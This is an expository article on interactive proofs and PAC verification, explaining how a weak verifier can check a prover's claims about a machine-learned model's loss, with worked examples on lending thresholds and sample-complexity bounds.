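# Interactive proofs and PAC verification of machine-learned models

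## Learned models, weak verifiers and interactive proofs

An interactive proof about a machine-learned model is a protocol between two parties, a prover and a verifier. The prover has the data or computing power to train or study a model, and makes a claim about it. The verifier has much less of both and does not trust the prover, but must decide whether to accept the claim. The verifier may ask questions, draw some data of its own and toss coins that the prover cannot see. In a good protocol, the verifier accepts true claims and rejects claims that are far from true, using much less data or computing power than it would need to repeat the prover's work.

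Leslie Valiant introduced probably approximately correct (PAC) learning, a mathematical account of learning from examples, in 1984. Interactive proofs came out of cryptography at about the same time, and Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff defined them in *The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof Systems* (1989). Goldwasser, Rothblum and colleagues combined the two subjects in *Interactive Proofs for Verifying Machine Learning* (2020), where they asked whether checking a learned model can take fewer resources than learning one.

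In the lecture slides *Interactive Proofs For Verifying ML*, Shafer (2026) describes a commercial version of the problem. A seller offers a model for $1,000,000 and reports 80% accuracy on a validation set. The buyer doesn't have the seller's data or servers, and training another model for comparison would defeat the point of buying one.

### A negotiating agent and two claims

The same difficulty arises with claims about behavior. Suppose a company has a software agent that negotiates for it, and discloses the agent's policy to a firm that is about to bargain with the agent. A policy is a function from situations to actions, or to probabilities of actions. A situation here contains all the information the agent has when it acts, including the sum at stake, the offers so far, and any promises it has made. The company claims that the agent accepts equal splits in 60% of situations and breaks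 a stated promise in under 1% of them.

Each claim needs an evaluation rule, which is a fixed way to score a situation and the policy's action in it. The first rule gives 1 if the agent accepts an equal split and 0 otherwise; the second gives 1 if the action breaks a promise. Both claims are then statements about an average score. They also need an agreed distribution of situations, which can determine whether they are true. If only one situation in 200 involves a promise, a policy that breaks every promise has a promise-breaking rate of 0.5%, and the owner's second claim is true of it.

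Even after disclosure, the firm can run the policy on any situation it chooses but not on all of them, because there are far too many.

### Distributions, loss and access to data

Learning theory represents the world that a model will meet as a probability distribution D over pairs (x, y), where x is an input and y its correct label. A hypothesis h is a function that predicts y from x. Its loss is the probability of a wrong prediction:

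L_D(h) = P[h(x) ≠ y]

A learner or verifier can't observe this number directly, but can compute the empirical loss, which is the share of mistakes on a finite sample. In their textbook *Understanding Machine Learning*, Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David (2014) use the example of papayas, where x is the fruit's colour and softness and y is whether it tastes good. Two papayas that look and feel alike can taste different, so even the best possible predictor may have a loss above zero. Their general definition of loss also allows any non-negative scoring function in place of the count of mistakes. An evaluation rule is such a function, so much of what follows about loss also applies to average scores for conduct.

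Access to data comes in two forms. Under sample access, a party receives random examples from D. Under query access, it chooses an input and learns the function's value there. Queries are more powerful but often harder to obtain. A hospital, for instance, can record the patients who come in but cannot produce a patient with a chosen combination of symptoms. The firm in the running example can query the disclosed policy at will, but it may have to rely on random samples for the situations that occur in practice.

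### How many samples an estimate takes

For a single average, Hoeffding's inequality gives the answer. Let m independent scores lie between 0 and 1, with true mean μ. Then for any margin ε > 0,

P(|sample average − μ| > ε) ≤ 2·exp(−2mε²)

Setting the right-hand side to an acceptable probability of failure δ and solving for m gives m ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²). If the firm wants to know the rate of equal splits to within five percentage points with 95% confidence, ε and δ are both 0.05, and m must be at least ln 40 / 0.005, or 738 situations. This number does not depend on how many situations are possible.

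A margin of five points is too wide for the claim about promises, since it cannot separate a rate of 1% from one of 5%. Reducing the margin to half a point multiplies the sample by 100, to about 73,800. Hoeffding's inequality is loose for rare events, and sharper bounds reduce this figure, but separating a rate of 0.99% from one of 1.01% still requires a very large sample under any bound. A workable test therefore has a tolerance gap, g. It must accept when the rate is at most some value a and reject when the rate is at least a + g. Either verdict is acceptable for rates between a and a + g.

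The inequality also requires the policy to be fixed before anyone draws the sample. This matters when the policy's owner is untrustworthy, because an owner who saw the 738 test situations first could adjust the policy to behave well on exactly those. The sample average would then not be evidence of how the policy behaves in other situations.

### Hypothesis classes and PAC learning

A learner's task is harder than checking one fixed model, because the learner picks its hypothesis after seeing the data, and some of the many candidates will do well on the sample by luck. If the set of candidates, called the hypothesis class H, is finite, the learner can apply Hoeffding's inequality to each member and add up the failure probabilities, which replaces ln(2/δ) with ln(2|H|/δ) in the sample-size bound. With a million hypotheses and the same margin and confidence as before, the sample grows from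 738 to 3,501. With 95% confidence, all million empirical losses then lie within five percentage points of the true ones, so the hypothesis that does best on the sample is at most ten points worse than the best in the class.

For infinite classes, the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, d, replaces the number of members. A class shatters a set of inputs if, for every way of labelling those inputs with 0s and 1s, some member of the class produces that labelling. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set that the class shatters. For example, threshold rules on a line answer 0 to the left of a cut and 1 from the cut onwards. They can shatter one point but not two, because no cut gives 1 to the left point and 0 to the right one. The class therefore has d = 1, although it is infinite. Joining d such thresholds end to end, each on its own stretch of the line, gives a class of VC dimension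 d.

An algorithm PAC learns H if, for every distribution D and every choice of ε and δ, it outputs with probability at least 1 − δ a hypothesis whose loss is within ε of a target. There are two versions of the target. The realizable case assumes that some member of H is perfect, and the target is zero. The agnostic case, which David Haussler formalised in 1992, drops the assumption and takes the lowest loss in the class as its target:

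L_D(h) ≤ L_D(H) + ε, where L_D(H) is the lowest loss that members of H can reach or approach

Agnostic learning takes (d + log(1/δ)) / ε² samples, up to constant factors. Some restriction on H is unavoidable because of the "no free lunch" theorem, which Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David prove. For every learner whose training set is smaller than half the domain, there is a task that some function solves perfectly but on which the learner has at least a 1/7 chance of a loss of 1/8 or more.

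In the realizable case, a verifier can measure the loss of the proposed hypothesis and accept if it is small. Goldwasser and colleagues point out that this takes on the order of 1/ε² samples whatever the value of d, whereas learning takes at least on the order of d/ε, so the gap grows without limit as d increases. In the agnostic case, measuring the loss doesn't show how the hypothesis compares with the rest of its class. A model with a loss of 15% may be far better than anything else in its class, or it may be poor, and telling which requires knowledge of L_D(H), which depends on every member of the class. PAC verification addresses this problem with an interactive proof that a model's error is close to the lowest in its class. The same problem arises with the seller's figure of 80% accuracy, since the buyer cannot tell from the figure alone whether 80% is good. The negotiating agent's owner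 makes a claim that is easier to verify, because neither 60% nor 1% involves a comparison with other policies.

### Interactive proofs and secret randomness

In an ordinary written proof, the prover sends a text and the verifier checks it. Goldwasser and colleagues in 1989 still required checking to be fast, but let the two parties exchange messages and toss coins privately. The protocol must be complete, meaning that an honest prover can convince the verifier of a true claim with high probability. It must also be sound, meaning that no prover can convince the verifier of a false claim except with small probability, even if the prover has unlimited computing power and deviates from the protocol. The verifier therefore has to trust only its own coins and need not know anything about the prover.

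MIT's *Lecture 11*, from a course on machine learning and cryptography, illustrates both conditions with a colour-blind verifier. Alice claims that a page has two colours on it, red and green. Bob, who cannot tell them apart, tosses a coin where Alice cannot see it. On heads he leaves the page as it is, and on tails he turns it upside down. He then shows her the page and asks how the coin landed. If there are two colours, Alice is right every time. If there is only one, the page looks the same either way, and she is right half the time. After 20 rounds a false claim survives with probability 1/2²⁰, less than one in a million. The protocol would not be sound if Alice could see the coin, because she could then answer every round correctly even if the page had only one colour.

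Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson (1991), in *Proofs that Yield Nothing But Their Validity*, use the same idea on a real mathematical problem. Two graphs (networks of nodes and links) are isomorphic if renaming the nodes of one turns it into the other. To test a prover's claim that two graphs are not isomorphic, the verifier secretly picks one at random, shuffles its node names and sends the result to the prover, who must say which graph it came from. If the graphs are not isomorphic, a powerful enough prover can always tell. If they are isomorphic, the shuffled copy gives no information about the verifier's choice, so a lying prover must guess, and m copies expose the lie with probability at least 1 − 2⁻ᵐ. At the time, nobody knew of short written proofs for this kind of statement.

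These two protocols require the verifier's coin tosses to stay secret, but other protocols do not. Shafi Goldwasser and Michael Sipser showed that every statement with a secret-coin proof also has a proof in which the prover sees the coins, using two extra messages. Randomness is still necessary because, as Goldreich and colleagues note, a verifier that tosses no coins can check only what a written proof could have shown. With coins and enough rounds, interactive proofs cover every problem that a computer can solve in a polynomial amount of memory. Most researchers believe this class is much larger than the class that written proofs cover.

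Those results concern a fixed input that both parties can read. When the claim is about an unknown distribution, the verifier has a second secret, the random examples it has drawn but not yet shown to the prover.

### Property testing

The verifier can also use approximation. In property testing, an algorithm called a tester tries to decide whether a huge object has some property or is far from having it, by looking at only a few places in the object. *Notes for the first lecture in a course on Property Testing* (Goldreich, 2016) defines the distance between two functions as the fraction of inputs on which they differ. An object is ε-far from a property if every object that has the property differs from it on more than a fraction ε of inputs. A tester must accept objects that have the property and reject objects that are ε-far, each with probability at least 2/3. For any other object, the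 tester may give either answer.

Ignoring borderline cases can greatly reduce the number of queries needed to check a property. Deciding exactly whether more than half the bits in an n-bit string are 1s requires a number of queries proportional to n, because a string with one 1 too few looks almost the same as a string with just enough. An algorithm that makes q queries can distinguish random strings of the two types with an advantage of at most q/n. The approximate question takes on the order of 1/ε² queries. The algorithm reads random positions and accepts if the share of 1s exceeds (1 − ε)/2. For ε = 0.1, Hoeffding's inequality gives 359 queries, regardless of n.

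The approximate question can also be trivial. Whether a string has an even number of 1s depends on every bit, but flipping one bit is always enough to make the number even, so no long string is far from the property and a tester can accept all of them. The running example has a milder version of this problem. A policy that breaks its promise in one situation out of a million is very close to a policy that never does, so a tester for "never breaks a promise" may accept it. Goldreich lists conditions under which it is worth settling for an approximate answer, including that nearly compliant objects are almost as useful as compliant ones. Whether this holds for promises depends on what is at stake in the one bad situation, which a count of situations doesn't measure.

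### Correct computation and good results

Cryptographers already have general protocols with which a weak client can check that a powerful server ran a given program correctly on a given input. A company could use such a protocol to prove that it trained a model by running the agreed algorithm on its data, but Goldwasser and colleagues give two reasons why this is not enough for the client to accept the model. First, the company may have used skewed or low-quality data, on purpose or by accident, and the proof would still be valid. Second, a training run can follow the algorithm exactly and still produce a poor model, for example because a neural network got stuck in a local minimum, a setting of its weights that no small change improves although much better settings exist.

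Both reasons come from a difference in what the verifier knows. When a client delegates a computation, both parties have the same fixed input, but in learning, the claim concerns a distribution that the verifier can only sample. A proof of the model's quality has to connect the model to that distribution. It doesn't have to show how the model was trained, so a model from a careless or secret training process passes if its loss is low enough.

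Suppose the negotiating agent's owner trained it on transcripts in which the parties rarely made promises, and then proved that the training software had run without error. The agent might still break half its promises. The proof would establish where the policy came from, but the firm would still have to test the policy on situations from the agreed distribution to find out how often the agent keeps its promises.

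## What PAC verification asks, and how a prover shows that no better model exists

PAC verification deals with claims that a model is nearly as good as any other in its class. Goldwasser and colleagues presented the definition at the Innovations in Theoretical Computer Science conference in 2021. A prover and a verifier exchange messages about an unknown distribution D, and at the end the verifier either outputs a model h or rejects. Both parties know the hypothesis class H, the margin ε and the acceptable probability of failure δ. The verifier's goal is a model that satisfies

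L_D(h) ≤ α·L_D(H) + ε

where α is a fixed number, 1 or larger. A class is α-PAC verifiable if some verifier and some honest prover meet two conditions for every D, ε and δ. Completeness requires that, with the honest prover, the verifier outputs a model satisfying the inequality with probability at least 1 − δ. Soundness requires that, whatever the prover does, the verifier outputs a model violating the inequality with probability at most δ.

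Suppose the best model in the class errs on 10% of examples and ε is 2%. The verifier may then output a model that errs on up to 12% of examples if α = 1, the standard in agnostic learning, or up to 22% if α = 2.

Soundness doesn't guarantee that the verifier gets a model, since any prover can force a rejection by sending nonsense. Completeness applies only to a prover that follows the protocol, so the verifier may reject an excellent model if the prover sends no evidence for it. Goldwasser and colleagues also require the protocol to be doubly efficient, meaning that the running times and sample sizes of the verifier and the honest prover grow at most polynomially in 1/ε, log(1/δ) and measures of the class such as its VC dimension d.

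The guarantee is relative to H, so a model can satisfy it and still have a high loss if every model in H does. *PAC Verification of Statistical Algorithms* (Mutreja and Shafer, 2026) offers another benchmark, in which the loss of the verifier's model must be at most ε above the expected loss of a specified algorithm. This suits the many practical methods that tend to work well although nobody has proved that they find a near-best model.

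### When the class contains a perfect model

If some model in H makes no mistakes, the verifier knows in advance that the lowest possible loss is zero, so it can easily check a model that the prover claims is perfect. The verifier draws 299 random examples and rejects the model if it gets any of them wrong. A perfect model always passes, while one with a loss above 1% passes with probability below 0.99²⁹⁹, or just under 5%.

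An honest prover that has learned from samples will usually have a model that is good but not perfect, so the test must allow some error. Goldwasser and colleagues have the verifier accept if the model errs on at most a fraction 0.9ε of a large enough sample. The verifier then accepts a model with loss at most 0.8ε, and rejects one with loss above ε, each with probability at least 9/10. The same test works, with the same unlimited saving over learning, if the best loss in the class is known only to be at most ε/2, because an honest prover can still find a model that passes.

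### When the best loss is unknown

Without such an assumption, the verifier also needs evidence about L_D(H), the best loss in the class. A prover can show that the best loss is low by producing one good model, but to show that it is high, the prover must show that every model in the class has high loss. A dishonest prover benefits from overstating the best loss. For example, a seller whose model errs 20% of the time, in a class where the best model errs 5% of the time, needs the buyer to believe that no model in the class does much better than 20%.

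Goldwasser and colleagues address this with a certificate of loss, a short piece of evidence that lets the verifier confirm that every model in H has at least a certain loss. The prover sends its model, the certificate and a claimed value ℓ in a single message. The verifier estimates the model's loss and uses the certificate to check that L_D(H) is not much below ℓ.

### A certificate for one threshold

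For example, a lender wants to use a credit score between 0 and 100 to predict whether an applicant will repay. The class contains all the rising thresholds, which predict default below some cutoff and repayment at or above it. A seller (the prover) offers a cutoff of 60. The lender (the verifier) finds that it errs on 30% of applicants and wants to know whether another cutoff would do better. The table gives the true distribution, which the lender doesn't know, as shares of all applicants. Scores are spread evenly within each band.

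| Score | Repaid | Defaulted |
|---|---|---|
| 0–20 | 5% | 10% |
| 20–40 | 5% | 10% |
| 40–60 | 10% | 20% |
| 60–80 | 14% | 6% |
| 80–100 | 16% | 4% |

The cutoff of 60 is the best one. It misclassifies 30% of applicants. Of all applicants, 20% scored below 60 but repaid, and 10% scored 60 or more but defaulted. A cutoff of 40 misclassifies 40% of applicants, and a cutoff of 80 misclassifies 38%.

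The seller names two regions as its certificate. Region A contains the applicants who scored below 50 and repaid, and region B contains those who scored 55 or more and defaulted. Each has a weight of 15%. A cutoff of 50 or higher predicts default for everyone in A, so it gets all of A wrong. A cutoff below 50 predicts repayment for everyone in B, so it gets all of B wrong. Every cutoff therefore has a loss of at least 15%. In general, if all of A lies to the left of all of B, no rising threshold can have a loss below the smaller of the two weights.

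The lender only has to check the two weights. By Hoeffding's inequality, 5,478 random applicants are enough to estimate both to within two percentage points with 95% confidence. If both estimates are 15%, the lender can conclude that no cutoff has a loss below 13% without testing any of the alternatives.

### What the factor of 2 means

The certificate shows that every cutoff errs at least 15% of the time, but the best cutoff errs 30% of the time. The best certificate of this kind is only slightly stronger. It puts both boundaries at a score of about 53.3, which gives each region a weight of 16.7%.

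Goldwasser and colleagues prove that a certificate for half the best loss always exists, and their construction produces the regions above. It starts from the best cutoff, whose mistakes here are 20% on the left and 10% on the right. It then lowers the left boundary from 60 to 50, which reduces the left-hand mistakes to 15%. The other 5% are applicants in the strip between 50 and 60 who repaid. The strip must contain at least as many who defaulted, because otherwise 50 would be a better cutoff than 60. The right-hand region can therefore grow into the strip until its mistakes also reach 15%.

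An honest prover may be able to certify only half the true value, so the verifier has to accept models whose loss is up to twice the certified value. This is why the protocol has α = 2. It also means that the verifier may accept a model when a better one exists. Suppose that in a different population, 15% of applicants score below 50 and all of them repay. Another 15% score 55 or more and default, and the remaining 70% score 55 or more and repay. Regions A and B again weigh 15% each, so the same certificate is valid. The seller offers a cutoff of 50, which errs on both regions and has a loss of 30%. Approving everyone would have a loss of only 15%. The lender can't reject the seller's model, because its measurements are the same as in the first population, where 30% was the lowest possible loss.

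A guarantee of twice the best loss plus ε is more useful when the best loss is small. If the best model errs 1% of the time, the guarantee is 2% plus ε, which may be good enough, but if it errs 25% of the time, the guarantee is 50% plus ε, which is no better than tossing a coin.

### Certificates for d thresholds

For a single threshold, the prover's help saves no samples, since learning the cutoff takes about as many as checking the certificate. Goldwasser and colleagues therefore study multi-thresholds, a class that joins d rising thresholds end to end and has VC dimension d. In the lending example, the lender could have d = 10,000 branches, each with its own cutoff, and a random example would be a random applicant at a random branch.

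For each branch i, the certificate now lists two regions, A_i and B_i, each with a claimed weight of ℓ_i. If the claimed weights are correct, the mistakes at branch i weigh at least ℓ_i, whatever the cutoff. Mistakes at different branches add up, so the total loss is at least ℓ = ℓ₁ + … + ℓ_d. If the differences between claimed and true weights sum to η, every model in the class still has a loss of at least ℓ − η.

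Estimating 20,000 weights one at a time would defeat the purpose, because an average branch accounts for only one applicant in 10,000. The lender only needs to know whether the list as a whole is roughly right, and it can check this with an identity test. An identity tester receives a full description of one distribution and random samples from another, and decides whether the two are the same or far apart. The usual measure of how far apart they are is total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability. Here the distributions range over 2d + 1 items, which are the 2d regions and one item for all remaining applicants. The certificate gives a weight for each item.

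Such a test needs roughly as many samples as the square root of the number of items, because it can count pairs of samples that match. Suppose a prover claims that 10,000 items are equally likely, and the verifier draws 1,000 samples. These form 499,500 pairs, and each pair matches with probability 1/10,000 if the claim is true, so the verifier should see about 50 matches. If half of the items never occur and the rest are twice as likely as claimed, it should see about 100. The verifier can tell these cases apart although it has seen at most a tenth of the items. Lists with unequal weights need a more elaborate test, which Goldwasser and colleagues take from 2001 work by Tuğkan Batu and colleagues.

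The full protocol has four steps:

1. The prover learns a near-best set of cutoffs, builds the certificate, and sends both along with the total ℓ.
2. The verifier estimates the loss of the cutoffs from on the order of 1/ε² samples, and rejects if the estimate exceeds 2ℓ + ε/3.
3. It draws further samples, assigns each to its region, and runs the identity test against the claimed weights. It rejects if the test fails.
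4. Otherwise it outputs the prover's cutoffs.

The prover must send its list before it learns anything about the verifier's samples, because otherwise it could choose weights to fit them. If the list passes the test, then except with small probability the best loss in the class, L_D(H), is at least ℓ − ε/4. The accepted cutoffs have a loss of at most 2ℓ + ε/2, which is then no more than 2·L_D(H) + ε.

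For fixed ε and δ, the verifier uses on the order of √d·log d samples, whereas agnostic learning takes on the order of d. The honest prover uses far more than either, about d³ up to logarithmic factors, because the identity test is sure to accept an honest list only if the list is extremely accurate, and the required accuracy increases with d.

### Whether the factor of 2 explains the saving

Goldwasser and colleagues prove that, without a prover, learning a model with at most twice the best loss in the class takes at least on the order of d/log d samples, and so does estimating that best loss. These bounds answer two objections they raise to the comparison with agnostic learning. The first is that the verifier accepts twice the best loss, and a learner with the same standard might also need fewer samples. The second is that the verifier may be able to estimate the best loss itself, which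 would make the certificate unnecessary.

Their proof starts from the problem of estimating how many of d possible items occur, when each either never occurs or occurs with probability at least 1/d. Gregory Valiant and Paul Valiant showed that this takes on the order of d/log d random samples, essentially because an item that has not turned up yet may be either rare or absent.

Goldwasser and colleagues convert this into a problem about thresholds. In the lending example, each item becomes a branch with at most two kinds of applicant. Low scorers repay and have a weight of half the item's probability, while high scorers default and have a weight of 1/(2d). Any cutoff must misjudge at least one of these groups if both are present, and the best cutoff misjudges only the lighter one. It makes no mistakes at a branch whose item never occurs, because that branch has no low scorers, and makes mistakes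 of weight 1/(2d) at every other branch. The best total loss is therefore the number of occurring items divided by 2d. With 10,000 branches, the best loss is 12.5% if 2,500 items occur and 37.5% if 7,500 occur. Anyone who could distinguish these two losses using a few samples could also solve the counting problem using a few samples.

A learner that aims only for twice the best loss could solve it too. With ε = 1/32, its model would have a loss of at most 28.1% in the first case and at least 37.5% in the second. The number of samples needed to measure the loss of one fixed model doesn't depend on d, so nearly all the difficulty must lie in the learning. The saving therefore comes from the prover rather than from the factor of 2, because the prover can list the weights of all the branches, and checking that list by looking for coincidences is easier than compiling it.

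This answer describes growth in d for a fixed ε. The full bound on the number of samples the verifier needs also includes a factor of 1/ε⁶, compared with 1/ε² for agnostic learning. At ε = 0.1, ignoring constants, the verifier's bound is lower than the learner's only when d exceeds about 60 billion. Goldwasser and colleagues expected that a better identity test would reduce the factor to 1/ε².

### Removing the factor of 2

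In the lending example, if the seller disclosed the whole table instead of just two weights from it, the lender could work out that 60 is the best cutoff. Mutreja and Shafer use this idea to build a protocol that achieves α = 1. It works for multi-thresholds and for all unions of d intervals, which are models that predict 1 on up to d separate stretches of a line and 0 elsewhere.

The prover divides the line into 12d/ε cells that contain equal shares of its own sample, and reports the weight of each label, 0 and 1, in every cell. The verifier runs an identity test on this description. If the description passes, the verifier computes and outputs the model with the lowest loss on it, so the prover never has to propose a model.

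The coarse description is accurate enough for this class. A union of d intervals has at most 2d endpoints, and its prediction is constant on any cell without an endpoint. Only the cells with endpoints can cause rounding errors, and their total weight in the description is at most 2d · ε/(12d) = ε/6. Even with the inaccuracies that the identity test may miss, every model's loss on the description is within ε/2 of its true loss. The model with the lowest loss on the description therefore has a true loss within ε of the best model's.

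Bun, Desai and Ferreira Pinto (2026) turn this into a general method in *Testing Distributions Against Bounded Distinguishers*. The prover sends a model and a description of D, and the verifier tests whether every model in H has about the same loss on the description as on D. The verifier can then check without any more samples that the proposed model is near-best on the description. The description only has to be right about the losses of the models in H, so the verifier doesn't need an ordinary identity test, which compares two distributions on every possible event and becomes infeasible when examples have many features. Testing whether 100 binary features are uniformly distributed, for example, takes on the order of 2⁵⁰ samples, or about 10¹⁵.

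This table compares the bounds for d = 10,000 and ε = 0.1. It omits constants and the dependence on δ, so the last column shows the bounds' relative sizes, not the number of samples needed in practice.

| Task | α | Order of samples | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agnostic learning without a prover | 1 | d/ε² | 1,000,000 |
| Multi-thresholds, Goldwasser and colleagues | 2 | √d·log d/ε⁶ | 920,000,000 |
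| Unions of d intervals, Mutreja and Shafer | 1 | √d/ε^2.5 | 32,000 |
| Unions of d intervals, Bun and colleagues | 1 | √d/ε² | 10,000 |

The later protocols thus give a stronger guarantee and also need fewer samples at an ordinary level of accuracy. Their dependence on d cannot improve, because the gap in sample complexity between agnostic learning and verification is never more than quadratic (Shafer, *Topics in the Theory of Learning*, 2023). For some classes there is almost no gap.

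The method still depends on the prover being able to describe the data well. Bun and colleagues assume that the honest prover already has an exact description of D, and they don't try to limit its work or the length of its messages. For intervals on a line, Mutreja and Shafer's prover can build an adequate description using on the order of d²/ε⁴ samples. For photographs or text, a description accurate enough to give the loss of every model in a rich class could be much harder to produce than a good classifier.

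## How few samples a verifier can use

For unions of d intervals, a verifier needs on the order of √d samples, compared with d for a learner. The √d dependence is optimal. Mutreja and Shafer proved in 2023 that, for every hypothesis class of VC dimension d, a verifier that achieves α = 1 on all distributions needs at least on the order of √d/ε² random samples. The bound holds however many messages the parties exchange, and even if the prover has unlimited computing power and knows D completely.

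### Why every class needs at least √d samples

The proof uses two distributions that the verifier must treat differently but can hardly tell apart. Both are uniform over d inputs that the class shatters. In the first, every label is a fair coin toss, so every model has a loss of 50%. In the second, each input is randomly assigned a probability of either 55% or 45% that its label is 1. Because the class shatters the inputs, it contains a model that predicts the more likely label for every input and has a loss of 45%.

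Suppose the labels are biased, and a dishonest prover behaves as an honest one would if they were fair. It claims that the labels are pure noise and offers an arbitrary model with a loss of 50%. If the labels were fair, completeness would require the verifier to accept. With biased labels and a margin of, say, 4%, a sound verifier must reject or output a better model. Either response would reveal the bias, so the verifier's own samples must contain enough information to detect it.

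One example from an input gives no information about the bias there, because the bias's direction is unknown, which makes both labels equally likely. The verifier learns something only when it draws the same input twice, since two labels from a biased coin agree with probability 50.5% instead of 50%. Drawing m samples produces about m²/(2d) such pairs. The surplus of agreements is proportional to ε² times the number of pairs, while the random fluctuation is proportional to the square root of that number. The verifier therefore needs on the order of 1/ε⁴ pairs, which takes on the order of √d/ε² samples.

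With d = 10,000, for example, 10,000 samples give about 5,000 pairs. The expected surplus of 25 agreements is smaller than the typical fluctuation of 35. Mutreja and Shafer make the argument rigorous with a 2008 theorem of Liam Paninski. The theorem implies that with 1,000 samples, any test's acceptance rates on the two distributions differ by at most about five percentage points.

### A class for which verification costs as much as learning

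Some classes need more than √d samples to verify. Goldwasser and colleagues construct a class for which both verifying and learning take on the order of d samples, up to a logarithmic factor. The inputs are n points, where n is on the order of d², and each model labels exactly half of them 1. The class is a random selection of such models in which any two share at most 3n/8 points labeled 1.

Suppose the correct label is always 1, so that a model's loss is the probability that a point falls in the half it labels 0. If all n points are equally likely, every model has a loss of 50%, so an honest prover can offer any of them and the verifier must accept. Now suppose instead that only the n/2 points that one model, f, labels 1 can occur, and that these are equally likely. Then f has zero loss, and every other model has a loss of at least 25%, because it labels at least n/8 of these points 0.

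A dishonest prover can still claim that all n points are equally likely. The verifier could refute this by noticing that points repeat twice as often as the claim implies, but that takes on the order of √n samples, or equivalently d. With fewer samples, many models in the class fit all the data the verifier has seen, so the verifier has little chance of outputting f.

This bound covers only proper verification, in which the verifier's output must belong to the class. A verifier that may output any function could solve the example by outputting the constant function 1, which is never wrong there but isn't in the class. The general bound of √d/ε² covers both kinds of verification.

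### Two ways around the bound

Both proofs depend on the verifier not knowing the best loss in the class. When the verifier knows the best possible result, as in a class with a perfect model, the number of samples may not depend on the size of the problem. Mutreja and Shafer give another example, the vertex cover problem, which asks for a small set of nodes in a network that touches every link. Suppose a city wants to put cameras at junctions so that every road has a camera on at least one end, but it can only see randomly chosen roads. Without a prover, finding the smallest set of junctions, or even one twice as large, takes on the order of n samples for n junctions.

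If the city knows that the smallest set has 500 junctions, a prover can propose 500, and the city can check them against 299 random roads, just as it would test a supposedly perfect model. That sample size is enough for a network of any size. If the city doesn't know the smallest size and wants to do as well as a standard greedy algorithm, verification takes on the order of √n samples, at least in networks where no junction has more than a fixed number of roads.

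The other way to avoid the bound is to assume that a fixed function determines each input's label. The hard case above needs an input's label to vary from one draw to the next. With fixed labels, a class that shatters the inputs contains a perfect model, so the hard case cannot arise. *On the Power of Interactive Proofs for Learning* (Gur, Jahanara and colleagues, 2024) shows that, for the class of all functions that polynomial-size circuits can compute, the verifier needs only on the order of 1/ε samples if the prover has unlimited computing power.

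### Telling distributions apart with the models in a class

Bun and colleagues connect PAC verification to a more general problem, which is to tell two distributions apart using only tests from a limited class. For a class F of functions with values 0 and 1, they define the fooling distance between distributions P and Q as

dist_F(P, Q) = the largest value of |E_P[f] − E_Q[f]| over all f in F

where E_P[f] is the average of f under P. If F contains every such function, this is total variation distance. A smaller F ignores differences that none of its members can detect. For example, F might contain all small decision trees over patients' medical features. Two groups of patients are then far apart only if some small tree picks out a subgroup that is noticeably more common in one of them. A tester for fooling distance must accept if an unknown distribution equals a given reference and reject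 if the distance between them exceeds ε.

In PAC verification, each model in the class has a corresponding function that is 1 on the pair (x, y) if the model predicts y wrongly from x, and 0 otherwise. The average of this function is the model's loss. Two distributions are therefore close in this fooling distance exactly when every model in the class has about the same loss on both. The verifier needs to establish that D and the prover's description of it are close in this sense. Any tester that works for every reference distribution gives a verification protocol that uses about as many samples as the tester. Bun and colleagues also show how to build a tester for labelled pairs from one for unlabelled inputs, so they can use existing testers.

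This reduced the number of samples the verifier needs for unions of d intervals from √d/ε^2.5 to √d/ε². The new number matches the general lower bound in both d and ε, so only the constants could improve.

The same method gives the first saving for unions of r disjoint rectangles in n dimensions, with n fixed. The verifier needs about r^(6/7) samples, multiplied by (log r)ⁿ and a large power of 1/ε. This saves samples only when r is enormous. In two dimensions, for example, r^(6/7)·(log r)² is smaller than r only when r exceeds about 10²⁴, ignoring constants and using natural logarithms. The general lower bound for this class is only on the order of √r, so a much better protocol may exist.

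Conversely, with some restrictions, Bun and colleagues turn a verifier for a class into a tester that decides whether labels are fair coin tosses or whether some model in the class predicts them with a loss below 50% − ε. The tester runs the whole protocol itself, giving the verifier samples from the unknown distribution and playing the prover as if the labels were coin tosses. If they are, this prover is honest and the verifier outputs a model with a loss of 50%. If some model in the class does predict the labels, a sound verifier must reject or output a model with a loss clearly below 50%. The tester can measure this loss with on the order of 1/ε² extra samples.

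A verifier therefore can't use many fewer samples than the best tester for this task. The equivalence is only partial because a verification protocol requires a tester for every reference, and this construction gives testers only for references with coin-toss labels.

This direction also gives lower bounds for a particular distribution of inputs, while the VC dimension describes only the worst case. Suppose we draw m inputs from the distribution and label them by tossing coins. The Rademacher complexity of the class is the average fit, suitably scaled, of the model in the class that fits these labels best. If that model gets more than a fraction 1/2 + 2ε of the labels right on average, and m is at least on the order of 1/ε⁴, the verifier needs at least on the order of √m samples. The bound applies even if the honest prover has to succeed only on that distribution, as long as the protocol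 is sound on all distributions.

### Statistical queries and adaptivity

Many learning methods work by measuring averages over the data, and Michael Kearns introduced a formal model of them in the 1990s. In this model, a statistical query is a yes-or-no question about a single example, such as whether an applicant scored below 50 and repaid. The reply may be any number within a tolerance τ of the probability under D that the answer is yes. Most known learning algorithms fit this model, including gradient descent, which repeatedly measures the average slope of the loss and adjusts the parameters to reduce the loss.

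An algorithm is adaptive if its later queries depend on earlier answers. Gradient descent is adaptive because each query concerns parameters computed from earlier answers.

If an algorithm fixes all k queries in advance, one sample of on the order of log k/τ² examples is enough to answer all of them, by the same argument as for a finite hypothesis class with k members.

Adaptive queries, which are chosen using the answers to earlier queries, can produce results that hold in the sample only by chance. Suppose an analyst has data on 1,000 patients, each with 1,000 yes-or-no features and a diagnosis, all set by independent coin tosses. The analyst first asks how often each feature matches the diagnosis. By chance, about half of the features match slightly more than 50% of the time and the rest slightly less. The analyst reverses the features that match less than half the time, takes a majority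 vote of all 1,000, and asks how often the vote is right. This last query is the only adaptive one of the 1,001. The vote is right for about 79% of patients in the sample but only 50% of new patients.

Drawing a fresh sample for every query would prevent this, but the number of examples needed would grow in proportion to k. Better methods add a little noise to each answer or compute it from a random part of the sample, so that the answers reveal little about individual examples. They need only about √k/τ² examples. Thomas Steinke and Jonathan Ullman proved in 2015 that the dependence on √k is unavoidable if the examples come from a large enough domain.

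The party that answers queries while the algorithm runs needs this many samples. Once the algorithm has finished, its queries and answers are fixed, so a verifier that draws its sample afterwards can check them as if the algorithm had chosen every query in advance. This takes on the order of log k/τ² samples. For a million queries, √k is 1,000 and the natural logarithm of k is about 14. Ngo and Kim (2026), in *Publicly-Verifiable Certificates for Statistical Algorithms*, and Mutreja and Shafer found this independently.

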